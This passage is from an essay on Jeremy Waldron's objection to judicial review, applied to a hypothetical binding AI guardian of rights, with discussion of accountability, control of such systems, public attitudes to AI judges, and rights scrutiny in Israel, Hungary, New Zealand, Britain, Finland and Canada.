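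Waldron also objects to outsiders, such as a former colonial power, dictating the answer to a dispute about rights. A court can also be an outsider, as the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council is when it hears appeals in London from Caribbean countries that were once British colonies. It has long been the final court of appeal for several of them. In a Jamaican case in 1993, it ruled that executing a prisoner after more than five years under sentence of death would usually be inhuman. Its judges did not live under Jamaica's laws, and many Caribbean politicians resented the ruling. Barbados replaced the London court with a regional one in 2005.

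For most countries, a binding AI guardian would be an outsider in this ordinary sense. American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, so a guardian for New Zealand would probably be a foreign product. New Zealand could run a copy on its own computers and adjust it using local cases, but people elsewhere would still have made most of the choices that shaped it.

A machine that New Zealanders had built themselves would less clearly be an outsider. When a former colonial power dictates an answer, the citizens lose the decision and another people gains it, but if a home-built machine settled the question, only the first of these wrongs would occur. Waldron's example involves both wrongs, so it cannot show how bad the first would be alone.

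### The right to a hearing

Harel and the legal scholar Tsvi Kahana replied directly to Waldron in *The Easy Core Case for Judicial Review* (2010). They defend judicial review as a way of honouring a right to a hearing, and don't try to show that courts reach better decisions. A person who thinks a law violates her rights should be able to voice her grievance, receive a justification for the decision that affects her, and have someone reconsider that decision in earnest. They think she has this right whether or not the hearing improves the result.

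Waldron could reply that a court with weak review also hears the grievance and gives reasons. To answer him, Harel and Kahana need the third part of the right, reconsideration, since a hearing before someone who cannot change anything may seem hollow. But under weak review the legislature could reconsider, provided it took the court's findings seriously.

In some ways an AI guardian could honour the right better than a court. The Supreme Court hears about sixty of the several thousand cases that people bring to it each year. A guardian could hear all of them, in any language, for as long as each person wanted. It could also give each person a written justification and reconsider the law whenever someone found a new argument.

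The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that courts are distinguished by the way people take part in them, by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) cite him in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* and observe that a trial before a machine that cannot respond to reasons is a contradiction in terms. Today's language models do change their answers when people argue with them, but the models in Coan and Surden's tests gave way to any argument, good or bad, and a hearing before such a judge is worth little.

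Chen and colleagues quote Waldron's account of why hearings matter, which is that legal procedures treat people with respect, "as though they had a view or perspective of their own to present". An AI guardian could follow such procedures exactly, but it is harder to say whether it would show respect by doing so. The respect may come from the society that set up the hearing, as it does when a town installs a ramp at the library, or it may have to come from the one who listens.

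A human judge can come to regret a ruling, as happened after the 1986 sodomy case. Justice Lewis Powell, who had cast one of the five majority votes, told a group of law students in 1990, after he had retired, that he had probably made a mistake. His admission had no legal effect, but the people who lost now knew that one of the judges who had ruled against them had come to see the matter as they did. An AI guardian might also give a different answer four years later, and its makers could announce the correction, but there would be nobody who had made the mistake and regretted it.

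Rost treats answering for a decision as part of accountability. Following the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, he divides accountability into openness, having to justify oneself to some forum, and facing consequences. A central bank meets all three conditions because it publishes minutes, its leaders testify before the legislature, and politicians can decline to reappoint them. Rost thinks this last check has no equivalent when the official is not a person. A government could easily replace an AI guardian, but the prospect of replacement would probably not restrain the AI as it restrains an official with a career to lose.

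How much it matters that judges are fellow citizens and AI systems are not depends on what a hearing is for. If a hearing is meant to catch mistakes, a patient and well-informed machine may do as well as a judge. If it is meant to have another member of the community consider your complaint and take responsibility for the answer, a machine can do this only if it is a member too. Harel and Kahana value the hearing independently of its results, which suggests the second purpose.

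### When no person ranks above another

A different account of what is wrong with unequal power makes the objection look weaker against AI. In *Rule Over None II* (2014) and *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people have a claim not to be the social inferiors of others. Someone is your inferior in this sense if, among other things, you have power over her that she does not have over you. On his view, democracy matters because equal opportunity to influence political decisions keeps any citizen from ruling another, not because having influence is valuable for its own sake.

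If farmers share a stream and one family controls the gate, the others must keep on good terms with that family, and they remain in its power even if it is generous. If an automatic gate instead divides the water by a fixed formula, the farmers have no more control than before, but none of them has to defer to another. They are not socially inferior to the gate, because social inferiority is a relation between people.

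Judicial review seems to place some citizens above others. Nine named people can block what everyone else's representatives have decided, and the others cannot remove them. Kolodny allows that some things can soften a hierarchy, such as rules that confine the powerful to an office or make them answer to the people below, and judges work under rules of this kind. But judges still have more power than other citizens. An AI guardian that nobody could control would not be a fellow citizen with a greater say, so citizens could not object that particular people had been given power over them.

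But the other half of her question, "Why not me?", would still need an answer. Citizens would have an equal say under the guardian only because none of them would have any, whereas Waldron wants each citizen's share to be as large as equality allows. The guardian would also bypass every citizen's ability to reason about rights, which Waldron argues institutions should respect. On Kolodny's account, therefore, one of the citizen's complaints against a court would not apply to the guardian, but another would.

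| Who has final authority | An ordinary citizen's say | People with more power over the result |
|---|---|---|
| Elected legislature | Small and roughly equal | Legislators, whom voters can remove |
| Court with strong review | Almost none | Judges, whom voters cannot remove |
| Guardian that nobody can steer | None | Nobody |
| Guardian that its makers can steer | None | The makers, and anyone who can direct them |

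The guardian in the third row would have to be as passive as the gate, which may be hard to combine with the abilities that made it attractive. A system that reasons about justice and acts on its conclusions is much less like a gate than a formula is. Republican political theory, which defines freedom as not being at anyone's mercy, gives a reason to worry about such a system. As Rost explains Pettit's version, people are unfree if some agent has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if it never interferes wrongly. Rost applies this to a superintelligent system that governs well. If the guardian counts as an agent, citizens could be at its mercy even with no human above them.

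Citizens would also need to know that nobody was controlling the AI guardian. In Rost's summary, Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Even if the guardian were free of anyone's influence, citizens who could not confirm this would have no more reason to feel equal than farmers who suspect that one family has a key to the gate.

### Who chose, trained and can change the system

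Real AI systems belong in the last row of the table. People choose the text a model learns from and the kinds of answers training rewards. They write its standing instructions, decide when to release a new version, and can withdraw the old one. If any of these people can change the guardian's findings, they have power over their fellow citizens, and Kolodny's objection applies to them.

The people who write an AI guardian's instructions could easily have more power than a judge. If nine judges review fifty laws in a year and split five to four on eight of them, a judge who changes her mind can alter at most those eight results, while someone who rewrites the guardian's instructions could alter any of the fifty. Adding one sentence that tells the system to treat property as a fundamental right might be enough to defeat rent controls, land reform and some taxes.

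The power would also be easier to hide. A judge who reversed her position on forty questions overnight would cause a scandal, and everyone would know whom to ask for an explanation. A company could change an AI system's positions just as much with a routine update, and outsiders might find out only if they retested the system on a set of old cases after every release.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Rost reports that the developer claimed trade secret protection, that the court could not compel it to disclose how the program worked, and that the court settled for requiring written warnings to judges about its limits. The judges could still disagree with the program's estimate, but legislators would have no such option if a secret system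 disabled their law. An unelected company would be overruling them for reasons they were not allowed to read.

Making the system public property would answer the complaint about secrecy, but someone would still need the power to correct its mistakes. If an ordinary majority of the legislature had that power, the system's findings would no longer bind the legislature. If a company or appointed board had it, that body would rank above other citizens much as judges do. Requiring two-thirds of the legislature to agree to a change would spread the power more widely but, like the rules for amending a constitution, would favour the side that had already won.

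The remaining possibility is to let nobody change the AI system. Then no living person would rank above any other, as Kolodny's account requires, but citizens would live indefinitely under the choices of the people who trained it. An old constitution also binds people who never voted for it, but each generation of judges can reinterpret it, whereas a frozen model would keep applying its original interpretation.

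So the claim that a guardian sets nobody above anybody else holds only for a system that no one can correct. Any guardian that people could safely use would have engineers who could correct it, and the citizen could put her two questions to them. Their answers would be weaker than those of judges, because judges publish opinions under their own names and senators have questioned them in public. The engineers might be citizens of another country, working for a firm with its own interest in the laws under review.

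### If some AI systems have rights

The remark about robot defendants would become serious if some AI systems had interests of their own. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, consider future systems that merit moral consideration. Their standard requires only a non-negligible probability, given our evidence, that the system has moral interests in its own right. Nobody knows whether any existing system has such interests.

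Having rights would not by itself qualify an AI system to be a guardian. On Waldron's argument, a system that could reason responsibly about rights and would be bound by the decision could claim only a vote, and a guardian has much more power than that. Rights would make the guardian less of an outsider, but Kolodny's objection would then apply to it, because it would be someone ranked above the citizens.

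They would also give it a stake in some of the laws it reviewed. A legislature might let companies delete AI systems they no longer need, and the guardian would then have to rule on whether systems like itself could be deleted. Waldron defends majorities that judge their own cause on the ground that everyone affected takes part, but this defence would not cover a guardian ruling alone.

Giving AI systems ordinary votes instead would raise the problem of copies. Bradley and Saad point out that such systems would be easy to copy and could be mass-produced soon after their creation. If every copy had a vote, whoever could pay for the most copies could win an election. If a thousand copies shared one vote, they might complain that they had lived separate lives since being copied and now disagreed. May's theorem would not help, because it assumes that the set of voters is already settled.

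A guardian with interests would be harder to hold to account. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, a computer emulation built from scans of many people's brains. To make her safe, the company that created her confines her, watches her, secretly places her in virtual tests and modifies her goals. Bradley and Saad argue that aligning a system like Emma could easily wrong it in several ways at once. Citizens who wanted an honest guardian would need to do many of the same things, such as testing it with invented cases that it believed were real and retraining it when its rulings went wrong. Nobody may do this to a human judge, partly because she is a person. If the guardian merited moral consideration, citizens might have to choose between leaving it unchecked and mistreating it. Bradley and Saad recommend delaying the development of such systems until people have resolved the ethical problems.

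### What people think of AI judges

Most surveys find that people prefer human judges. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 percent of Americans found computer risk scores unacceptable in parole decisions and 42 percent acceptable. It also describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng in which participants were generally averse to AI judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than other participants did.

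People may be somewhat more relaxed about AI that helps with legal matters without deciding them. In the survey reported in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), participants rated the fairness of AI in general at 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 5, just below the midpoint. When asked whether the benefits of AI outweighed the risks in legal consultation and mediation, their average answers were about 3.3. This is only a hint, because the differences are small and the questions were not the same.

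In an experiment published in 2022, Chen and colleagues asked a large sample of Americans to read a story about John Smith, who loses in every version. In one, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, he asks for bail after the police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he is awaiting sentence for manslaughter because a bank teller had a fatal heart attack when he robbed her. The researchers varied at random whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. They described both as highly competent so that participants would not assume the algorithm was worse.

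Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer than the algorithmic ones. But a hearing raised the ratings of both, even though John's hearing before the algorithm only involved speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants saw an algorithm that gave John a hearing, or a decision he could understand, as about as fair as a human who did not. An exploratory analysis suggested that people favoured the human mainly because they expected a more accurate and thorough decision, and that they cared less about whether the decider understood John's position or gave him a voice.

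This is some evidence against the idea that people want a fellow human to hear them. If they mostly want accuracy, they might accept an algorithm with a better record, as Chen and colleagues suggest. However, the story favored the algorithm by telling participants that it could assess John's credibility and emotions through the hearing, which many people would doubt of a real system.

In a larger follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants. They compared purely human and purely automated courts with mixed courts, in which a human judge consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. They also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly, according to a seminar announcement in the Dutch law journal NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness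 Gap*. Adding a human judge closed the fairness gap even when the review was brief, except among Black liberal participants, for whom the gap only narrowed. This seems hard to reconcile with Kim and Peng's finding that minorities are more open to AI judges, so it is too early to say which groups would trust an AI guardian.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. Suppose two courts use the same algorithm, but the judge spends an hour on each case in one and thirty seconds in the other. The experiments suggest that the public would think the courts about equally fair, although the algorithm makes nearly all the decisions in the second. A legislature could make a binding AI guardian much more popular by having an official sign its findings, without giving citizens any more control over them.

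This is why perceived legitimacy cannot stand in for actual legitimacy. A procedure has perceived legitimacy if people regard it as fair, and actual legitimacy if there are good reasons, which the losers could accept, for letting it settle the matter. Waldron is concerned with reasons of this kind, and a poll showing public approval does not provide one. The British monarchy has been popular for decades, but few people think its popularity is a reason to let the King veto laws. Perceptions still matter in practice, since people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, and a guardian that most citizens despised would not last long.

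The experiments also concern a different kind of decision from a guardian's. John Smith loses under rules that nobody in the story disputes, and he objects to how somebody applied them to him. When a guardian overrules a legislature, a citizen who objects is objecting to who makes the rules. Someone might let a machine rule on a smudged camera lens and still refuse to let it rule on abortion.

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, came closer to the position of Waldron's losing citizen. They studied losers' consent, the willingness of people who lose a collective decision to accept it as legitimate. An AI interviewer talked with participants for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on three issues: raising the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should favour domestic workers. The researchers then built a visual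 map of the interviewees, where people could explore others' views, listen to recordings and read about the experiences behind those views. After each proposal, a screen announced how the majority had voted.

In a randomised experiment with 181 people, those who used the map rated the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. They also saw others as more rational and more worthy of respect. But they were not consistently more willing to engage with people they disagreed with, partly because the map sometimes made the divisions more obvious.

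The AI in this experiment helped the losers hear from the people who had outvoted them, but it made no decisions, and the result was attributed on screen to a majority vote. The sample was small, and the decisions did not affect anyone's wages or job. The operators of an AI guardian could build a similar map around its rulings, and it might raise the ratings too, but the citizens on the map would not have made the decision.

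## When the legislature does not work

Waldron confines his argument to societies that meet his four assumptions, and many defenders of courts reply that their own societies do not. They say that politicians draw unfair voting districts, governments rush bills through, and majorities sometimes despise the people whose rights are at stake. Waldron answers them in the last part of his 2006 essay.

Waldron thinks his assumptions are easier to meet than critics suppose. Democratic institutions in good working order need not be perfect, but the people who run them must make a reasonable effort to achieve political equality. He also thinks a general commitment to rights is not rare. Almost everyone who argues for judicial review imagines a society whose bill of rights reflects, to some degree, what its citizens believe.

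Either assumption can fail, and Waldron accepts that his argument against strong review then fails too. But he denies that this justifies strong review, because even a worse legislature still has to be compared with the courts. If legislators take bribes, judges in the same country may too, and a court that is no less corrupt than the legislature offers no remedy.

### Repairing the legislature or relying on judges

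When a legislature no longer represents people or deliberates properly, Waldron asks whether the society can improve it, and whether courts should have the final say on important rights if they would decide better. A society might answer yes to both, since people held without trial cannot wait ten years for electoral reform. But he warns that giving courts the last word may make reform harder, because legislators may never develop the habit of taking rights seriously.

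Courts have sometimes made reform easier. Tennessee's legislature had not redrawn its districts since 1901, so by 1960 a vote in one county could count many times as much as a vote in another. Members who owed their seats to the old map had little reason to change it. In 1962 the Supreme Court let voters challenge the map in federal court, and within a few years states across the country had to redraw their districts. Waldron complains that American courts have otherwise "scarcely dared" to intervene in redistricting, the state of which he calls disgraceful. In 2019, after he wrote, the Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear complaints about districts drawn to favour a party.

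### "Discrete and insular minorities"

The best-known account of when courts should distrust a legislature is the fourth footnote of *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping milk with added vegetable fat across state lines, and Justice Harlan Stone wrote that courts should generally defer to legislatures on economic laws. In the footnote he added that "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities" might stop the political process from protecting them as it ordinarily would, and that courts might then need to examine a law more closely.

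John Hart Ely, whose case for limits on majorities was narrower than Dworkin's, developed the footnote into a general theory in his 1980 book *Democracy and Distrust*. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) summarises the two kinds of breakdown Ely had in mind. In one, the people in power are "choking off the channels of political change" to stay there. In the other, everyone can vote, but representatives of the majority keep disadvantaging a minority out of hostility or because they refuse to see what they have in common with it. Ely thought judges could then stand in for the minority and ask how a law would affect it. Critics objected that he cared too much about fair procedure and too little about the rights themselves.

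Waldron finds that emphasis on procedure attractive. He calls Stone's footnote an excellent description of a case outside the core, but he reads it narrowly. Every vote has losers, and he argues that even a group that always loses, such as Bolsheviks in the United States, is not entitled to special protection for that reason alone. A distinct group also does not qualify just because a law concerns its rights. He takes "insular" to mean that a group shares so few interests with outsiders that it cannot build coalitions. Dairy farmers can support wheat farmers on one bill and ask for their help on the next, but a small sect that other politicians avoid has nobody to bargain with.

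Waldron thinks "prejudice" may be too weak a word for deep and partly unconscious hostility between groups. But he distinguishes such hostility from reasonable disagreement. He says opponents of abortion are not prejudiced just because others do not share the religious convictions behind their view.

Judges would have to draw this line, and a judge who dislikes a law will be tempted to find hostility behind it. Waldron's narrow reading limits this risk, because a court that protects one isolated minority gains no general power over laws on campaign spending or abortion. He warns against using such minorities as a "Trojan Horse" for judicial review. A society should do whatever best secures their rights, which may not involve a court. He argues that the main difference in the campaign against segregation was between federal and state institutions rather than between courts and legislatures.

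### Where a minority's friends are

Judicial review cannot help a minority if nobody outside it cares about its rights. Waldron calls such a case "not only non-core but hopeless". The argument for judges therefore depends on the minority having sympathisers, mostly in the political elite. On this argument, sympathetic judges can do more than sympathetic legislators because they need not fear angry voters.

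If ordinary people sympathise with the minority more than elites do, the argument favours the legislature, because elections give ordinary people an influence over parliament that they have no similar way to exert over courts. Waldron finds it striking that defenders of courts always seem to assume that elites are the sympathetic ones, an assumption he says fits "ancient prejudices" about democracy.

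The assumption has some support from American surveys, in which Doherty and Pevnick report that political elites are more tolerant than the general public. But this is an average and may not hold in a particular case. In the Pennsylvania slave-catcher case, the elected legislature had protected the minority.

### Israel since 2023

Israelis have spent almost four years arguing over whether their legislature needs a strong court to restrain it. In 2023 Benjamin Netanyahu's government began overhauling the judiciary. One bill would have let 61 of the 120 members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, reinstate a law that the Supreme Court had struck down. The bill passed its first reading before mass protests led Netanyahu to freeze it, according to The Times of Israel's *A voter's guide to judicial reform*. A Hebrew translation of Waldron's (2006) essay, *ליבת הטיעון נגד ביקורת שיפוטית*, appeared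 in the Hebrew year 5783, which ended in September 2023.

In the core case, Waldron would have little reason to object to such a bill, since a legislature willing to use the power would be under something close to weak review. Supporters of the overhaul argued similarly that unelected judges were blocking the programme of an elected government.

But Israel may not be a core case. The Knesset has one chamber, and a government with a majority there faces few other checks. Waldron suggested in 2005 that weaknesses in New Zealand's single-chamber parliament may have put the country outside his argument. Palestinians in the West Bank live under Israeli military rule but cannot vote for the Knesset, so it does not represent everyone it has power over. These facts weaken Waldron's objection to the court, though by his own reasoning they do not show that the court should have the last word.

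The government then turned to how judges are chosen. Appointing a Supreme Court justice had required seven votes on a nine-member committee, so the three justices on it could together block an appointment. A law of March 2025 replaced the committee's two Bar Association members with lawyers chosen by politicians. It also lowered the requirement to five votes, including votes from both the coalition and the opposition. Simcha Rothman, one of the overhaul's architects, called it inconceivable that judges should have a veto over who joins them.

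In June 2026, all eleven justices hearing a challenge to the law questioned whether it threatened judicial independence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court raises concerns over biased judges after committee overhaul*. They had good reason to ask, but they also had a stake in the case, which concerned how politicians would choose their future colleagues. Israel has no body that both sides trust to decide whether the legislature or the court needs restraint.

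In that autumn's election, a bloc led by the former military chief Gadi Eisenkot won a majority with support from Arab parties. The journalist David Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Knesset moves to dismantle Netanyahu government's judicial reforms* that on the night of 30 November the Knesset voted 60 to 43, in a first reading, to restore the old committee. As of early December, the bill still needed two more readings, and Eisenkot had not yet formed a government.

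Waldron asks whether a society can repair its own legislature, and for those who saw the overhaul as damage, the election showed that it can. The repair was hasty, though, and a Knesset legal adviser acknowledged that making such changes under tight deadlines, before a new government existed, was not the preferred procedure. JNS's *Knesset begins reversing Netanyahu government's judicial and media reforms* quotes Roy Folkman, a member of Eisenkot's party, warning that a simple majority cannot amend Israel's Basic Laws, which serve as its constitution. Yet the bill he was defending would amend one, and it passed its first reading with the votes of half the Knesset's members.

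### A rushed law in Hungary

After 2010, Hungary's government was able to remake the Constitutional Court because it had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. Even a court with strong review offers little protection against a majority large enough to choose its judges.

That government lost power in 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which also has a two-thirds majority. On 3 November parliament passed a law on the protection of state assets, 26 hours after it was introduced. Vallach's *Maďarský Ústavný súd rozhodol o zákone o ochrane štátneho majetku* reports that President András Baka refused to sign the law and sent it to the Constitutional Court, which struck down several provisions on 3 December. Origo's *Én a helyében boldog lennék és sikerélményem lenne* (2026) quotes a lawyer who points out that Tisza had nominated both the president and the judge who presided,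 and that no judge dissented.

The ruling suggests that judges can sometimes check the party that chose them. But one of the court's objections was that the law restricted the rights of minority investors in private investment funds, who are hardly an isolated or despised group. Stone would probably have left such an economic law to the legislature. The 26 hours are more relevant to Waldron's first assumption, because legislators cannot hold hearings and several rounds of debate in that time. One rushed bill does not show that a parliament has stopped working, but a long series might.

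### Falling short of a machine

A defender of a binding AI guardian could try to use the same exception. If an AI system decides questions of rights better than a parliament does, the parliament might seem not to be working.

Waldron's first assumption concerns fair process, and a better machine does not make elections less fair or debates less open. If its existence were enough to make a legislature dysfunctional, a healthy parliament would stop working properly whenever a company released a better model. The machine's advantage is only an outcome-related reason for giving it authority.

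To use the exception for legislatures that do not work, a defender of AI guardians would need evidence of unequal votes, banned opposition candidates, debates closed to the public, or lasting hostility towards an insular group. They would also need to show that the country's courts have the same faults or are too weak to help. Being an outsider, which counted against an AI system in the core case, might then be an advantage, because the system would not need votes or belong to the hostile majority.

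### AI as a source of harm to minorities

Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that AI systems now threaten minorities much as Stone and Ely feared majorities would, and that courts or other independent bodies should review these systems. She is writing about scoring systems that governments buy from private firms, not AI that reviews laws.

These systems learn from past data, which may contain too few members of a minority, or too many in the wrong context. In Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool helped identify families in need of child welfare services. Officials were more likely to receive referrals about Black families, sometimes over things as minor as a missed doctor's appointment, so the data probably overrepresented these families. In West Virginia, a vendor's secret formula cut a disabled woman's public care funding from $130,000 to $72,000, and a court agreed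 that this violated due process. Teachers in Houston won a case over a secret program that their employer used to evaluate them.

The Houston and West Virginia cases mostly illustrate the danger of secrecy. Only the Pennsylvania case directly concerns a racial minority, and Katyal wrote in 2022 about tools that differ from today's language models. But unrepresentative data may be a worse problem for an AI guardian. An insular minority, especially one with its own language, will probably have written little of the text a model is trained on, while hostile outsiders may have written a good deal about it. The guardian could therefore be least accurate about the people it was meant to protect.

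Katyal's remedy is to separate the system that decides from the body that reviews its decisions. If a court could overrule the AI guardian, the court would have final authority again. If a country adopted the guardian because its courts were corrupt, it would have nobody suitable to review the guardian.

### A guardian for a limited time

Waldron allows that in some societies the drawbacks of judicial review might be "worth bearing for the time being". By analogy, a country might give an AI guardian binding power for five years, and only over election laws and laws aimed at an insular minority. This guardian would be easier to test than one that ruled on abortion, because many violations in a broken system are not open to reasonable dispute. Almost everyone outside the country would agree, for example, that a law taking the vote from one ethnic group violates a right.

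The people an AI guardian is meant to restrain might switch it off. A party that can replace a constitutional court can also replace a model, or order officials to ignore it. The guardian would need officials willing to obey it against the government's wishes, and such officials could protect an honest court instead. An AI guardian therefore makes most sense where those officials exist but the judges are prejudiced.

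Timing is another problem, because the party that has broken a legislature will not vote to create a guardian against itself. The country would have to set up the guardian while the legislature still worked and keep it in reserve, so somebody would have to certify when it was needed.

Someone would have to certify that the legislature had broken down. The ruling party would deny that anything was wrong, and it might control the judges. A guardian that certified the breakdown itself would be deciding when to give itself power. Foreign experts would be more independent but might be slow. In May 2026 Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, asked the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional experts, for an opinion on attempts to remove him. Parliament removed him in July. In November the opinion was still not expected until December, according to *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika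 szolgálóleánya* (2026) in Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper hostile to the new government.

A fixed trigger, such as a cancelled election, would be quicker, but rulers could avoid it by choosing another method. The amendment that removed Sulyok also bars people from standing for parliament again once they have served 12 years or three terms. Fidesz, the former governing party, has challenged the rule at the European Court of Human Rights, saying it excludes political rivals (Infostart, *A Fidesz a bíróságra ment a parlamenti képviselők mandátumának időkorlátja miatt*, 2026). According to Magyar Nemzet, the rule affects half the members of the opposition groups but nobody in Tisza's parliamentary group.

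This looks like Ely's first kind of breakdown, in which the people in power shut out their rivals. But Tisza is a new party, so any limit on long service would fall mainly on its opponents, and supporters of term limits value them for making room for newcomers. People who want fair elections could reasonably disagree about whether this rule makes elections more or less fair. Whoever certified a breakdown on this evidence would be settling that disagreement, and the losing citizen could again ask why the certifier should be the one to decide.

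### Whether legislators would grow careless

Waldron mentions speculation that American legislatures, especially in the states, neglect rights because their members know the courts will correct them. He writes that he does not know how far this is true.

The example used to test Fallon's argument can show how much harm carelessness might do. In that example, the legislature enacted 40 laws that violated rights, and a court that caught 60 percent of them left 16 in force. Suppose an AI guardian catches the same share, but legislators who rely on it stop checking their bills and enact 70 such laws. The guardian strikes down 42 and leaves 28 in force, which is still 12 fewer than a careful legislature would leave without a guardian.

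The greater danger comes when a temporary guardian's term ends. Until legislators recover their old habits, all 70 violations will stay in force, 30 more than before the guardian arrived. If these figures hold for each parliamentary session, two such sessions would add 60 violations, cancelling the 60 avoided over five sessions under the guardian.

A fast AI guardian could also make legislators more careful. Courts often strike down a law years after it passes, when its sponsors have won re-election on it. A system that rejected a bill within a day would embarrass the people who had just voted for it. But legislators could more easily rely on a quick and reliable check to catch violations for them, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger. A well-functioning parliament could find out by having a system review a random half of its bills, telling members in advance which half, and comparing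 how many violations the members caught themselves in each half.

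## Advice without a veto: rights scrutiny before a law is passed

A legislature could get some of the benefits of an AI guardian without letting it disable laws. The system could warn members about a bill's effect on rights and leave the decision to them. Waldron says he respects the argument for such warnings. Legislators can miss a question of rights when a bill seems to be about something else, such as marriage formalities, working hours or historic city centres. In the 1990s the Texas city of Boerne refused to let a crowded Catholic church enlarge its building, because of rules protecting the historic district. Whoever wrote those rules was probably thinking about old buildings, not freedom of worship.

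Waldron thinks this argument supports weak review and nothing stronger. A reviewer can point out that a preservation law restricts a church and leave the legislature to decide whether the church should win. If the legislature keeps the law, the losing citizen can still be given the usual answer, that representatives she helped to elect made the decision. The argument also supports an arrangement without courts, in which an attorney general has a nonpartisan duty to check bills and publicly identify any rights issues.

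### Warnings in New Zealand and Britain

New Zealand's Attorney-General must tell the House of Representatives about any provision in a newly introduced bill that appears inconsistent with the country's Bill of Rights. The Attorney-General is a minister and may be reporting on a colleague's bill, though government lawyers prepare the advice. Parliament can pass the bill anyway. The courts cannot refuse to apply the resulting law, but they must prefer a meaning consistent with rights if the words allow one.

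The law on prisoners' votes shows that a report can identify a conflict with rights but cannot stop Parliament from passing a bill. In 2010 the Attorney-General reported that a bill to take the vote from all sentenced prisoners was inconsistent with the right to vote, but Parliament passed it. In 2015 the High Court formally declared the ban inconsistent with the Bill of Rights. Five years later, under a different government, Parliament gave the vote back to prisoners serving less than three years. Another government introduced a bill in 2025 to restore the full ban, and its own Attorney-General reported against it. The issue is awkward for Waldron because the prisoners who lost the vote also lost their say in choosing the Parliament that decides.

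When Waldron wrote in 2006, a New Zealand court's declaration had no legal effect on lawmaking. Since 2022 the Attorney-General has had to notify Parliament of each declaration, and the government must respond within six months, though it may refuse to change the law.

In Britain, the minister in charge of a bill must state before its first main debate either that it is compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, or that she cannot say so but the government wants to proceed. Ministers rarely make the second statement, but one did in 2023 for a bill to detain and remove migrants who arrived in small boats.

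A minister may make the first statement if the balance of arguments favours compatibility, even if a lot of doubt remains. Suppose a bill has five doubtful clauses, each with an independent 60 percent chance of surviving a legal challenge. A minister who judged them one at a time could call the bill compatible, although the chance that all five would survive is only about 8 percent.

Parliament also has its own reviewer, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, with six members from each House. It has legal advisers and publishes reports on bills. The legal scholars Murray Hunt, Hayley Hooper and Paul Yowell counted more than a thousand references to its reports in parliamentary debates between 2000 and 2010, but could trace far fewer amendments to the reports. In 2023 the committee reported that the migration bill would breach several of Britain's international obligations, but Parliament enacted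 it weeks later with its main provisions intact.

Judges' declarations have had more effect. British courts made a little over forty declarations in the first two decades of the Human Rights Act. Higher courts overturned about ten, and governments or Parliament acted on nearly all the rest. Prisoners' votes were again the exception. A Scottish court declared Britain's ban incompatible with the Convention in 2007, but the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep it in 2011. Britain's usual compliance does not show that advice alone is enough, because a citizen who loses in Britain can go to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the country in international law.

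In *Parliamentary Bills of Rights* (2015), the political scientists Janet Hiebert and James Kelly concluded that the reforms had changed lawmaking in New Zealand and the United Kingdom much less than supporters hoped. Governments seldom gave up a policy because of an adverse finding, and party discipline usually got the bill passed. In Britain, checking a bill against rights often became an estimate of whether the government would lose in court. Waldron would dislike this, because a parliament that predicts what judges will think is not forming its own view.

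Studies of published warnings may still understate the influence of rights scrutiny. Suppose officials privately find problems in 100 draft bills, and ministers fix 70 of them before introduction. The other 30 receive adverse reports, and Parliament amends five. Someone who counted only the reports would conclude that warnings work 17 percent of the time, although scrutiny had improved 75 of the 100 bills. Ministers may also drop a good policy because they fear an adverse report, which would leave no public record either.

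### Finland's committee

In Finland, bills are reviewed by parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, whose 17 members come from different parties. They hear evidence from constitutional scholars and publish an opinion on a bill. By long custom, the rest of parliament treats this opinion as binding. If the committee finds a conflict with the constitution, parliament must amend the bill or pass it by the procedure for changing the constitution. That procedure requires a two-thirds majority after the next election, or a five-sixths vote to treat the matter as urgent.

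In 2024 Finland's government proposed a bill to let border guards turn away asylum seekers whom it believed Russia was sending across the border. The committee found that the bill conflicted with Finland's human rights obligations, but allowed parliament to pass it as a temporary exception. The bill passed by 167 votes to 31, just over the five-sixths majority it needed.

Waldron would have less reason to object to this committee than to a court, because voters elect its members. But an ordinary majority usually cannot overrule it, and the members rely heavily on scholars whom nobody elected. Finland has thus turned advice into something close to a veto, mostly by habit, and an AI system's advice could gain similar force in the same way.

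### Canada's notwithstanding clause

Canadian courts can refuse to apply a law that violates the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. But section 33, the notwithstanding clause, lets an ordinary majority pass a law that operates despite certain Charter rights for renewable periods of up to five years. The clause can override freedom of religion, freedom of expression and equality rights, among others, but not the right to vote.

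The Australian legal scholar Jeffrey Goldsworthy argued in 2003 that this clause answers the democratic objection to strong review. If legislatures rarely use it, he said, that is the voters' choice, and Waldron has to respect it. Waldron cannot reply that voters are in awe of judges, because that would show the same lack of faith in ordinary citizens that he criticises in defenders of courts.

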